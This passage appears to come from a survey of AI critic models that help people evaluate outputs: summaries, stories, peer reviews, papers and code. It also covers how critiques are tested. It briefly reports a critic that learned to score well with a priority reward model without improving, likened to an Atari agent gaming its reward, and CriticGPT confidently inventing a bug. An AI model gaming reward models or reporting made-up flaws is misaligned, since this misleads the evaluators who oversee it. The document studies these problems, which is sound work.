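Most of the 2022 critic's critiques of summaries were about missing content. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labelers who saw the critic's suggestions recorded more flaws in every category. The increase was largest for Coverage (missing content) and modest for Accuracy. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones.

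Omissions are hard to notice from a summary alone. A reader who doubts a claim can search the source for it, but a summary that never mentions the video game gives the reader nothing to search for. The only way to find the omission is to read the source, which is the work a summary is supposed to save. In this experiment the passages were between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long, and labelers had instructions to read only as much as they needed to write their critiques, so they could stop before reaching the missing detail.

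Omissions are also a good way to mislead people. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write deliberately misleading summaries and suggested two kinds of flaw. One was a false claim that contradicts something hard to find in the passage or only implied by it. The other was leaving out an important detail that readers would easily overlook.

Once a critique names a missing detail, the reader can quickly confirm the omission, but deciding whether it matters takes longer. Suppose a passage contains 60 facts and a good summary includes 8 of them (invented figures). A critic could truthfully say that any of the other 52 is missing, but perhaps only two of those omissions would be worth mentioning. The evaluator needs a sense of the whole passage to know which two, so a critique saves less work in judging whether an omission matters than in spotting it. This difficulty probably explains why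 so many of the additional flaws were minor.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques labelers found with assistance were unimportant. Labelers also agreed no more often when comparing two critiques than when comparing two answers, even though each critique covered only one complaint.

More recent work on critiquing summaries adds little on this point. The 2025 projects by Yu and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues, described earlier, both included summaries but used other models to score the results. Those scores don't show whether the critiques were about omissions or inaccuracies, or whether a person would have cared.

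### Feedback on stories

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong when someone simply prompts a language model to comment on a story. In the story, Doug and Molly find a stray dog in the park and carry it home. They post an ad but never find the owner, and they keep the dog.

The model wrote that it was unclear why the couple would post an ad if they decided to keep the dog in the end. The story does explain this, because they kept the dog only after the ad failed. The model also wrote that the story had grammatical issues, citing "While they were there they found a stray dog", which lacks at most a comma. The real mistake is in the opening sentence, where the couple decide "to go the park".

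Stahl and colleagues wanted to train a critic to do better without writing model feedback for it to imitate. They used three criteria:

- *Priority*: the feedback identifies the story's biggest problem.
- *Specificity*: the feedback is valid and applies to this story in particular.
- *Actionability*: following the feedback would make the story better.

The existing StoryFeedback dataset contained human ratings of 1,920 model-written feedback texts on these criteria. For each criterion, Stahl and colleagues trained a small model that scores feedback on a story from 0 to 1. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority, where 1 would be a perfect match. Specificity is probably the easiest to learn because feedback that mentions Doug, Molly and the dog is clearly about this story. Judging priority requires identifying the story's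 problems and comparing them.

Even the priority ratings came from fairly easy cases. Three quarters of the rated feedback was about stories that had been deliberately damaged by translating them into another language and back, swapping sentences or deleting one. So the raters often had an obvious candidate for the biggest problem, which they wouldn't have with most real drafts.

The reward for feedback $f$ on story $s$ is the plain average of the three scores:

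$$R(s,f)=\frac{r_{\text{priority}}+r_{\text{specificity}}+r_{\text{actionability}}}{3}$$

An average lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Suppose one piece of feedback misses the main problem but gives clear instructions about a smaller one, and scores 0.3, 1.0 and 0.9 on three criteria. Another identifies the main problem but doesn't explain how to fix it, and scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Both average 0.73, although a writer might reasonably value them very differently.

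Stahl and colleagues used this reward to train three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three collections of stories, with average lengths of 62, 302 and 735 words.

They then trained versions of one model, Gemma-2-9b, with some of the rewards removed. Three larger language models compared the versions' feedback in pairs and voted for the more constructive feedback in each pair. The table shows each version's average rank among the eight, so lower is better.

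| Rewards used | StoryFeedback (62 words) | Storal (302 words) | WritingPrompts (735 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4.53 | 5.86 | 5.00 |
| All three | 4.03 | 5.44 | 4.13 |
| All but priority | 4.33 | 3.32 | 3.37 |
| All but specificity | 4.22 | 4.19 | 4.25 |
| All but actionability | 5.71 | 5.59 | 5.40 |
| Actionability only | 3.08 | 2.15 | 3.10 |
| Specificity only | 4.18 | 4.01 | 4.26 |
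| Priority only | 5.94 | 5.47 | 6.48 |

Dropping actionability from training made the critic rank worse, though hardly at all on Storal. Dropping specificity made little difference on two of the three collections, probably because the untrained model already scored above 0.94 for specificity. Surprisingly, dropping priority made the critic rank better on the two collections of longer stories, and training on priority alone made it rank worse than no training on two of the three. The judge models didn't agree strongly, so small differences between ranks mean little.

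Stahl and colleagues also had five native English speakers with writing or editing experience rate the feedback. Each rated the same 600 texts, 150 from each of four critics, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
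| Gemma, actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training on all three rewards raised the scoring model's priority score from 0.67 to 0.93 on the StoryFeedback test stories, but human ratings of priority barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. The critic may have learned to score well with the priority model without getting better at finding the biggest problem, much like the Atari agent whose reward rose while its game score fell. Training on actionability alone led to higher human ratings on every criterion, including priority.

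The raters' agreement was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or different uses of the scale, but some is probably taste. Stahl and colleagues say that the biggest problem in a story can depend on what its author intended, and the raters had not written the stories. Nobody rewrote the stories, so the ratings show that the feedback looked useful to experienced readers, but its effect on the writing is unknown.

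The emphasis on actionability also reflects the purpose of the feedback, since writers want to know what to change. Evaluators usually don't need a suggested fix, so the best critic for writers may not be the best one for people labeling training data.

### Essays

Essay feedback usually has to help a student learn, which makes it harder to evaluate than story feedback. Stahl and colleagues cite studies suggesting that careful use of AI writing assistants may improve the writing of high school students and language learners. They also cite work in which models invented strengths and errors in language learners' essays. Other researchers have rewarded critic models for the revisions students make to their essays, but that requires either records of real revisions or a model that simulates a student.

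If a critic supplies corrected sentences, a student can improve an essay by pasting them in without learning anything. Stahl and colleagues warn that writers who always receive ready-made solutions may stop working out problems for themselves. Actionability, the quality that raters of story feedback valued most, could therefore be a drawback in a classroom.

A critique of an argumentative essay may be as hard to judge as the essay itself, so it may not help the evaluator. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. A good critique of the answer might raise a complex economic question, and settling that question might require predicting the effects of climate change.

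### Feedback on reviewers' drafts

Peer reviews are short critical essays. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a large controlled experiment on giving reviewers feedback at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference that received 11,603 submissions.

Before reviewing began in October 2024, each paper was randomly assigned to one of three equal groups, in which none, half or all of its reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI agent posted comments that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

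The agent commented on three kinds of problem:

- *Vague criticism*: it asked the reviewer to be more specific.
- *Misunderstandings*: it pointed to parts of the paper that might already answer the reviewer's question.
- *Unprofessional remarks*: it asked the reviewer to rephrase them.

Thakkar and colleagues avoided much of the problem of taste because their agent did not suggest new criticisms of the paper. It never had to assess whether a paper was novel or important, only to detect when a reviewer had called it "not novel" without saying why.

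Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate comments and nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then checked, for example, that the feedback was constructive and did more than repeat the review. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 of the 22,467 reviews in the feedback group. Of the others, 2,692 needed none and 829 had feedback that failed the tests twice.

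Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback from the agent, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The comparison slightly favors the agent because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but got no comments, many of which were already good. If reviewers revised none of those, the share for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still more than twice the control group's. The revised reviews incorporated 12,222 of the agent's suggestions.

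The feedback lengthened reviews by about 14 words on average. Reviews grew by 21 words across the entire feedback group and by 7 in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but that figure overstates the effect because they had chosen to revise, and those who submitted early were more likely to do so.

In a blind comparison, machine learning researchers found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. In the feedback group, authors and reviewers also wrote longer responses to each other during the discussion period, and reviewers were more likely to change their scores afterward. These results are good evidence that feedback got some reviewers to explain themselves better, but not that those reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

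### Critics of scientific papers

A critic that reviews the paper itself must address its novelty and importance. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides the work among several agents. One summarizes the paper's claims, methods and evidence. Others search for related work, write a short history of the field, and look for competing methods and datasets that the authors should have compared against. Another set of agents asks skeptical questions about novelty and technical soundness and tries to answer them. A final agent writes the review. Each review takes about ten minutes and costs about $1.20.

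Omissions are hardest to find when a paper leaves out a comparison with another method. An evaluator who suspects a gap in a summary can read the source passage, but a reviewer looking for a missing comparison has the entire literature to search. A critic that names a specific missing method gives the reviewer something to look up. The reviewer still has to decide whether the authors should have known about the method and whether the comparison would have changed anything.

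Goyal and colleagues tested ScholarPeer on 1,786 submissions to ICLR from 2020 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared ScholarPeer's reviews with those of other systems. The table shows how often ScholarPeer won and lost against some systems that could also search the web. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Technical accuracy | Analytical depth | Significance assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
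| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% / 36.0% | 66.1% / 25.5% | 71.9% / 14.8% | 70.0% / 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7% / 27.4% | 50.8% / 39.5% | 75.2% / 15.7% | 72.1% / 26.4% |
| Agent Review, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.3% / 31.2% | 77.1% / 16.4% | 76.0% / 13.1% | 77.0% / 21.9% |
| Agent Review, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.5% / 36.0% | 29.5% / 58.8% | 66.1% / 19.2% | 54.9% / 44.6% |

ScholarPeer has its smallest advantage on technical accuracy, the easiest of these qualities to check, and it lost on that measure to the Claude version of Agent Review, another multi-agent system. Its large advantages on significance are harder to interpret because no one can establish a paper's significance at review time. The judge can tell whether a review discusses significance at length and with references, but not whether its conclusion is right. Agent Review also did much better when it ran on Claude, the same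 model as the judge. Claude may write better reviews, or the judge may prefer reviews that resemble its own.

### Four people, one critique

People who use the same critic may start to share its opinions. Wang and colleagues looked at this in a very small study. They chose a paper that ICLR 2025 had rejected after its reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A 3 means reject, a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, and an 8 means accept. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a rating. Four new people then rated the paper using the critique, and two of them also looked at the paper itself.

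| Who rated the paper | What they relied on | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four original reviewers | Their own reading | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four new people | The same AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| ChatGPT | Each original reviewer's written comments | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| ChatGPT | Its own critique | 8 |

The new ratings were much closer together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone near the borderline, so that they moved too little from that starting point. If so, the agreement would not show that the ratings were reliable, because the same list would have influenced all four.

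The study can't establish this because it covers only one paper and four raters. Wang and colleagues also picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed, so almost any new group would probably have disagreed less. The original reviewers heard from the authors before giving their final ratings, but the new raters couldn't. A better test would give some raters the critique and others only the paper.

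The last row of the table points to a different problem. ChatGPT took its own critique as support for a clear acceptance, while four people thought the same text described a borderline paper. They had the same list of strengths and weaknesses but weighted the items differently. An evaluator can learn from a critique that a paper tests its method on only two datasets, but not how much that should matter.

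All four people found the task easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought it improved their output. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought the quality was worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

### When evaluators want different things

These differences in weighting lead to an objection that Saunders and colleagues raise against their own approach. Using critiques to train a model assumes that a good enough answer would have no valid critique left, which can be false when people want incompatible things.

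Consider a news summary that can either include the background or stay short. The long version invites the critique that it is too long, and the short one that it leaves out the background. Both complaints are true, and no summary of the story escapes both. Let $f_k(a)$ be 1 if flaw $k$ applies to answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{e,k}$ be how much evaluator $e$ minds that flaw. One simple way to describe the evaluator's dissatisfaction is

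$$D_e(a)=\sum_k w_{e,k}\,f_k(a)$$

Suppose Ana gives missing background a weight of 3 and excess length a weight of 1, while Ben's weights are the reverse. Ana prefers the long summary, which gets a penalty of 1 from her while the short one gets 3, and Ben prefers the short one. If a developer pools their judgments, both weights average 2 and the summaries tie. A model trained on this data would have no basis for ranking either summary higher, although each reader has a clear favorite.

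Saunders and colleagues reply that a strong critic could make such tasks easier, because people can rank the critiques they care about without having to find them all. Ana and Ben would see the same two complaints but rank them differently. The developer would then know why they disagree and could adapt the model to each. An ordinary rating would show only that Ana preferred one summary and Ben the other.

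Critiques could also resolve some disagreements that arise because one evaluator has missed something. Saunders and colleagues mention evaluators who don't recognize a slur or miss a subtle implication. If a critique explains the slur, evaluators who had approved the text may change their minds. Neither Ana nor Ben has missed anything, so a critique can only make their disagreement explicit.

The reply holds only if the complaints a person cares about are on the list and easy to find. The 2022 critic ranked its suggestions by how likely a typical labeler was to accept them, which favors widely shared complaints over personal ones. The top few suggestions can leave out a complaint that the evaluator would accept, as in the coronavirus example.

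Training data can also erase differences between people's judgments. Stahl and colleagues caution that their critic learned the consensus of a particular group of raters and could discourage dialects, unconventional styles and storytelling from other cultures. To adapt a critic to each reader, a developer would need to record which critiques each person chose, but developers usually merge everyone's judgments into a single label, which discards that information.

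## Testing whether a critique is right and useful

Readers can often settle whether a flaw exists, even if they may never agree on how much it matters. Researchers test critiques in four main ways. They check the critic's verdict, have a model revise the answer using the critique, compare the critique with flaws that experts have already identified, or ask people to rate it. Each test is more expensive than the one before, mainly because it needs more human judgment.

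A problem from *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the team that built SCRIT, helps show how the tests differ. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn takes 24. How many lawns can the three mow together in two hours? A model worked out that they could mow 2.5, 2.5 and 5 lawns, rounded the halves down, and answered 9. But the three share the work, so they finish a lawn every 12 minutes and mow 10. A good critique would say that the solution shouldn't have rounded down.

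### Verdict accuracy

The test that takes the least work scores only the critic's verdicts. A researcher collects answers already known to be right or wrong, asks the critic to end each critique with a verdict, and counts the correct verdicts. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the official one, and in code it can run the tests, so nobody has to read the critiques. ProcessBench also requires the critic to identify the first wrong step. The score should be compared with a baseline, such as the score of a critic that approves every answer.

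This test's weakness is that a critic can reach a correct verdict for a false reason. Suppose a critic rejects the nine-lawn solution because "Shawn can mow only four lawns in two hours". Shawn can mow five, but the solution is still wrong, so the critic gets the same credit as one that pointed out the rounding. An evaluator who found that this critique was false might then accept the wrong answer.

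Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why this is common. A model that solves a mathematics problem with bad reasoning will rarely reach the right answer, because there are so many wrong ones, but a critic that picks the better of two responses can easily be right by chance. In one of their examples, a critic compares two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first for its better structure, but says that both are factually correct. The human annotator preferred the first because the second was inaccurate and blamed the revolution mainly on the king's weakness.

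Wang and colleagues used comparisons from HelpSteer3 to measure how often a critic's critique was flawed when its choice was correct. The rate was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter critic. These figures may be too high because the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention could count against the critic.

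Tang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to critique solutions to 100 competition problems from CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark that scores critics by their verdicts. Graduate students in technical subjects then judged the quality of each critique, including its reasons.

| | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |

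Tang and colleagues summarize this as about 30% of low-quality critiques passing the benchmark, but their table shows that about 86% passed, because their verdicts were correct. Low-quality critiques made up 30.1% of all critiques and about 32% of those that passed, so the 30% figure is closer to the share of passing critiques that were low quality.

The "verdict wrong" column is hard to interpret. When a critic approved a wrong solution, the students judged only whether the critique's analysis contradicted its verdict. A critique that praised a wrong solution without contradicting itself could therefore count as high quality.

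Explanations of code have the same problem. For the *FindTheFlaws* collection, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain why 648 programs were right or wrong, and programmers checked the explanations. In 323 cases, about half, the programmers found problems in the explanation even though its verdict was right. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because half of the programs contained bugs that GPT-4 had missed, and it wrote those explanations after being told there was a bug.

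### Revision

The revision test checks whether a critique is useful. A model rewrites the answer using the critique, and the researcher checks whether the new answer is better. Some developers also use the result as a training reward. If a program can check the answers, the test requires little more than extra computation. It also penalizes false complaints about a correct answer when they lead the model to make that answer worse.

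*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had Llama-2-70B revise answers to mathematics and coding problems using feedback from different sources. Its revisions were right 5.33% of the time with its own feedback, 12.47% with feedback from InternLM2-20B, a better critic, and 42.34% with feedback that people had checked and corrected. Better critiques led to better revisions, which supports judging critiques by the revisions they lead to. But GPT-4 had drafted the human-checked feedback with the correct answers available, so some of it may have given the solution away.

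A strong model can also succeed with a useless critique. If it reads the nine-lawn solution and the false claim about Shawn, it will probably redo the calculation and answer 10, because it gets a second attempt and the critique indicates that the first answer was wrong. If a test contains only wrong answers, even a critique whose specific claims are all false provides that hint.

To separate the two effects, let $a_0$ be the share of original answers that are right, $a_c$ the share after revision with the critique, and $a_\varnothing$ the share after revision without one. Then

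$$a_c-a_0=(a_\varnothing-a_0)+(a_c-a_\varnothing)$$

Measuring what a critique adds requires a control in which the same model revises the same answers with only an instruction to improve them. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the original answers, $a_\varnothing$ the accuracy after this control revision, and $a_c$ the accuracy after revision with the critique. Then $a_\varnothing-a_0$ is the gain from a second attempt, and $a_c-a_\varnothing$ is the gain from the critique. If the three accuracies were 40%, 53% and 55%, for example, the critique would account for only 2 points of the 15-point gain.

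Lan and colleagues included this control. The table shows averages over the models they tested. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as translation and summarization, GPT-4 graded the revisions from 1 to 10.

| Feedback given to the revising model | Mathematics and code answers right | Grade on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by people | 43.66% | 7.12 |
| Written by the model itself | 13.01% | 5.48 |
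| None | 14.44% | 5.16 |

The models did slightly worse with their own feedback than with none on mathematics and code, and slightly better on the other tasks. Without the no-feedback results in the last row, a reader could have credited the feedback with improvements that the models made just as well on their own.

Saunders and colleagues ran a version of this control on summaries in 2022. In conditional refinement, their model wrote several critiques of its own summary and rewrote the summary using the one with the highest helpfulness score. The control was direct refinement, in which the model rewrote the summary without a critique. In both cases, the model then used its critiqueability score to choose between the new version and the original, so it could leave a good summary alone.

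Only the large models gained much from refinement. For these models, critiques beat direct refinement only when the model could choose from several, and more choices helped. One unselected critique did not seem to help more than trying again. Saunders and colleagues describe these results as somewhat noisy.

Direct refinement also did better with more computation. When the model wrote eight direct refinements of the same summary and kept the one with the best critiqueability score, the method was competitive with refinement from selected critiques and may have beaten it. Writing eight new summaries from scratch and keeping the best did about as well as using selected critiques. Direct refinement may do well because the selection applies to finished summaries, whereas a well-chosen critique can still lead to a bad rewrite.

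These comparisons show how hard it is for a critique to beat other uses of the same computation. They are less informative about how useful a critique is to a person, who may want to know why a summary needs rewriting.

In RealCritic, the same model critiques a solution and then corrects it, and it is scored only on the corrected answer. The benchmark contains 2,093 solutions to problems from eight collections, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. About half of the solutions are right, so a model that leaves every solution unchanged scores about 50%. To make critiquing harder, Tang and colleagues favored wrong solutions from strong models. They also favored right solutions from weak models, which often contain vague or mistaken steps.

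Each model also solved the problems from scratch, then critiqued and corrected its own solutions. The table shows the average share of right answers.

| Model | Solving from scratch | Correcting its own solutions | Correcting other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
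| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Another useful control is to have the model solve the problem from scratch. Four of the six models did no better when they critiqued and corrected another model's solution than when they solved the problem alone. Qwen2.5-72B-Math did almost 9 points worse at correcting. A researcher who compared its correction score of 58.7% only with the 50% baseline would conclude that its critiques were helping.

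Only o1-mini improved its own solutions on average, and part of that gain looks suspicious. On ARC-Challenge, a set of fairly easy science questions, it got only 68.1% right at first and 87.5% after critiquing its own solutions. Every other model got at least 86% on the first try. It seems unlikely that o1-mini was so much worse at easy science, so some of its first answers may have failed for another reason, such as their format.

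A model could also bypass the critique by solving the problem before criticizing, or by pointing out errors and then giving its own solution instead of fixing them. Tang and colleagues had another model look for both shortcuts. Experts reviewed a sample of 100 critiques, and 98% followed the required procedure.

Using a weaker model for the revisions would make it harder to succeed without a good critique, but a weak model may fail to use a good one, as in the martial-arts story. The test also gives no credit for a true complaint that leaves the final answer unchanged. If a critic points out that a proof skips a step, the revising model might fill the gap and reach the same conclusion. A program that checks only the conclusion would not detect that the proof had improved.

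### Known flaws

Another way to test a critique is to compare it with a reference flaw, which someone inserted or documented in advance. Saunders and colleagues used this method because a labeler who accepts a critique might be recognizing a real flaw or being misled by a false complaint about a good answer. They asked the writers of deliberately misleading summaries to record the flaw they intended, then check whether other labelers' critiques covered it. CriticGPT's inserted bugs also serve as reference flaws.

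The researcher gives the critic the flawed answer without the description of its flaw. A person or a model then judges whether the critique describes the same problem, because matching words would miss correct critiques that are phrased differently. For the nine-lawn solution, the reference description might be "rounds down the partial lawns". The critique "treats the three as if they worked separately" should also count, because that is why the rounding is wrong.

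Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws for tests like this. It has five datasets, with flaws from different sources:

| Dataset | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4 inserted errors into expert solutions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical exam questions, which two clinicians annotated |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to science questions, and experts made them subtler |
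| CELS | Models argued for both answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and experts commented on every sentence |
| Python650 | GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs, and programmers assessed its arguments about them |

The science solutions took the most care. The researchers told the experts, most of whom had a relevant doctorate, that each solution should fool even a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. Each solution also needed one clear first error that other specialists would agree on. The experts changed the drafts in 165 of 198 cases.

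Real mistakes are harder to document. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, or whether British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their main results. In the surgery arguments, 479 of 2,383 sentences got a complaint from only one of the two reviewers. These sentences can't serve as reference flaws because the experts disagree about them, although a critic that objects to one might still be right.

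Known flaws also let evaluators test whether a critique catches mistakes that a check of the final answer would miss. In four of the altered TheoremQA solutions, the inserted error happened to leave the final answer correct.

In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) scored models on two tasks. The match task measures only whether the model's verdict is correct. In the error-grading task, a Claude model judges whether the tested model described the same error as the expert. Some of the tested models were also versions of Claude, so the grader may have favored their wording. One part of the test contains only flawed explanations that reached the right verdict about a program. The model has to find the flaws, so it can't pass this part by getting the verdict right.

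A test based on known flaws measures recall better than precision. It needs some penalty for extra complaints, or a critic could score well by listing every possible problem. But penalizing every complaint that isn't on the experts' list also lowers a critic's score for finding real flaws the experts missed, as in the independent test of code reviewers described earlier.

Inserted flaws can be so artificial that they are easy to spot. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training classifiers to tell whether contractors had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that the bugs had no obvious giveaway. Still, the bugs weren't typical of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

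### Reference critiques and automatic graders

CriticEval uses complete reference critiques instead of known flaws. GPT-4 drafted these references, and people reviewed and corrected them. GPT-4 also compares each critique being tested with its reference and grades it from 1 to 10. The reference always counts as an 8, so the grader has a fixed point of comparison.

The references made the grades more reliable. Lan and colleagues measured agreement with human graders by rank correlation, where 100 means that two graders ranked the critiques in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. GPT-4's correlation was 66.18 with the references and 47.26 without them, while human graders averaged 79.03. The best of the weaker models reached only 38.97 with the references. Agreement was higher for grades of corrected answers than for grades of critiques, with GPT-4 reaching 82.10 on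 corrected answers and people averaging 87.04.

GPT-4 also had too many roles in this benchmark. It drafted the reference critiques, graded all the critics and was itself one of the critics. It scored 7.84, close to the 8 for the references, while Claude-instant scored 5.88 and GPT-3.5 scored 5.21. GPT-4 may well have been the best critic, but it may also have lost fewer points because its critiques resembled its own drafts of the references.

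In January 2026, Wang and colleagues compared three ways to check a critique automatically. They used 49 critiques, each comparing two responses to a HelpSteer3 question, that they had already labeled correct or incorrect:

- *Judging alone*: a model reads the critique and decides whether it is correct, without seeing a human critique.
- *All points*: a model lists every point in the critique and in a human critique of the same responses, then measures how much the lists overlap.
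- *Core points*: the same, but the model leaves out nitpicks and keeps only the main arguments.

The overlap can be measured as recall (the share of the human's points that the critique covers), precision (the share of the critique's points that the human also made) or F1, which balances the two. The table shows how many of the 49 critiques each method labeled correctly.

| Checking model | Judging alone | All points, F1 | All points, recall | Core points, F1 |
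|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 46 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

Every model did better with a human critique for comparison, and the weakest model improved the most. With only 49 cases, the difference between 45 and 46 isn't meaningful, but the difference between 13 and 37 is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with core points because it was much cheaper than Gemini and nearly as accurate. They avoided recall because a critic trained to maximize it can learn to mention everything.

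GPT-4o mini got only 13 labels right, far fewer than random guessing would. This could happen if most of the 49 critiques were flawed and the model approved nearly all of them. In that case, a program that rejected every critique would have done about as well as Gemini did when judging alone. The methods based on overlap need a human critique of the same responses, but most datasets contain only labels.

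### Human ratings

Human rating is the most expensive test because every new version of the critic needs new ratings. It is also the most direct test of whether a critique is good, since the rater reads it and can weigh its merits against its mistakes. CriticGPT's evaluation in 2024 is a useful model. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to answer these questions about each critique:

| Question | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
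|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known problem? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

The last question gives the overall rating. On the others, a 4 means the contractor is unsure. The separate questions keep a critique's strengths from hiding its faults.

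Each contractor saw four critiques of the same answer side by side and did not know who or what had written them. In the evaluation, nobody rated their own critiques. Contractors had to explain their ratings in writing. More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of tasks (14% for the median contractor).

McAleese and colleagues then used the ratings only to compare critiques within each group of four. One contractor might give most critiques a 5, and another might give the same ones a 3, so averages across contractors are noisy. But if the same contractor gives one critique a 5 and another critique a 6, the second wins that comparison however strictly that contractor rates. Each group of four has six pairs, and a tie counts as half a win for each critique.

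The researchers summarized the wins with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. If critics A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that a contractor prefers A's critique is

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is $-100/400=-0.25$, and $10^{-0.25}\approx 0.56$, so the probability is $1/1.56\approx 64\%$. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so a score of 1,200 is meaningful only when compared with another critic's score.

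The formula can also convert a preference rate into an Elo lead. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 62.8% of the time, a lead of about 91 points. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time, a lead of at least 240 points. A critic's Elo score therefore depends on the answers in the test, so scores from different tests aren't comparable.

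McAleese and colleagues warn that raters' stylistic preferences may make a model's critiques look better than they are when there is no known bug to refer to. Even with the author hidden, a rater could often guess from a critique's length whether a model or a contractor wrote it. In the part of the training data that included contractors' critiques, theirs averaged 126 tokens and the model-written ones averaged 310. A rater might also take a longer critique for a more thorough one, although the instructions favored concise critiques.

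Raters can also struggle to tell a real flaw from an invented one. For the encryption program mentioned earlier, CriticGPT pointed out the discarded tag, but it also wrote that the program imports a Python library under the wrong name and could load an older, insecure library by mistake. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug. It is probably the one about the name, because the program uses the library's normal name, and the name CriticGPT recommended belongs to a separate version. A programmer who has never installed both versions could easily believe the complaint, especially since it is worded as confidently as the comment about the tag.

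In their main evaluations, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a description of a known bug. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had one, which makes the ratings more reliable, but the description also makes their job easier than an evaluator's. A contractor who already knows about the bug will recognize a brief or badly explained critique of it as correct, while an evaluator without the description might dismiss the same critique.

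## Testing whether critiques help human evaluators

Researchers test whether critiques help people who don't already know about the flaws by giving two groups of evaluators the same answers, showing the critiques to only one group, and comparing the results. Saunders and colleagues ran a trial like this on summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues ran one on code in 2024.

### Flaws in summaries

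The 2022 trial used three answers to each question. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote the first answer. A labeler wrote an honest second answer, then a third with a deliberate flaw meant to mislead. Six other labelers, who had not seen the passage, each reviewed one answer. Three of them, one for each answer, also saw eight critiques from the model.

The labelers wrote down every flaw they could find and rated the answer from 1 to 7. They had no time limit, and Saunders and colleagues asked them to take long enough to cover every possible critique in at least 90% of cases.

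| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which the labeler found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading answers in which the labeler found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of the labelers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

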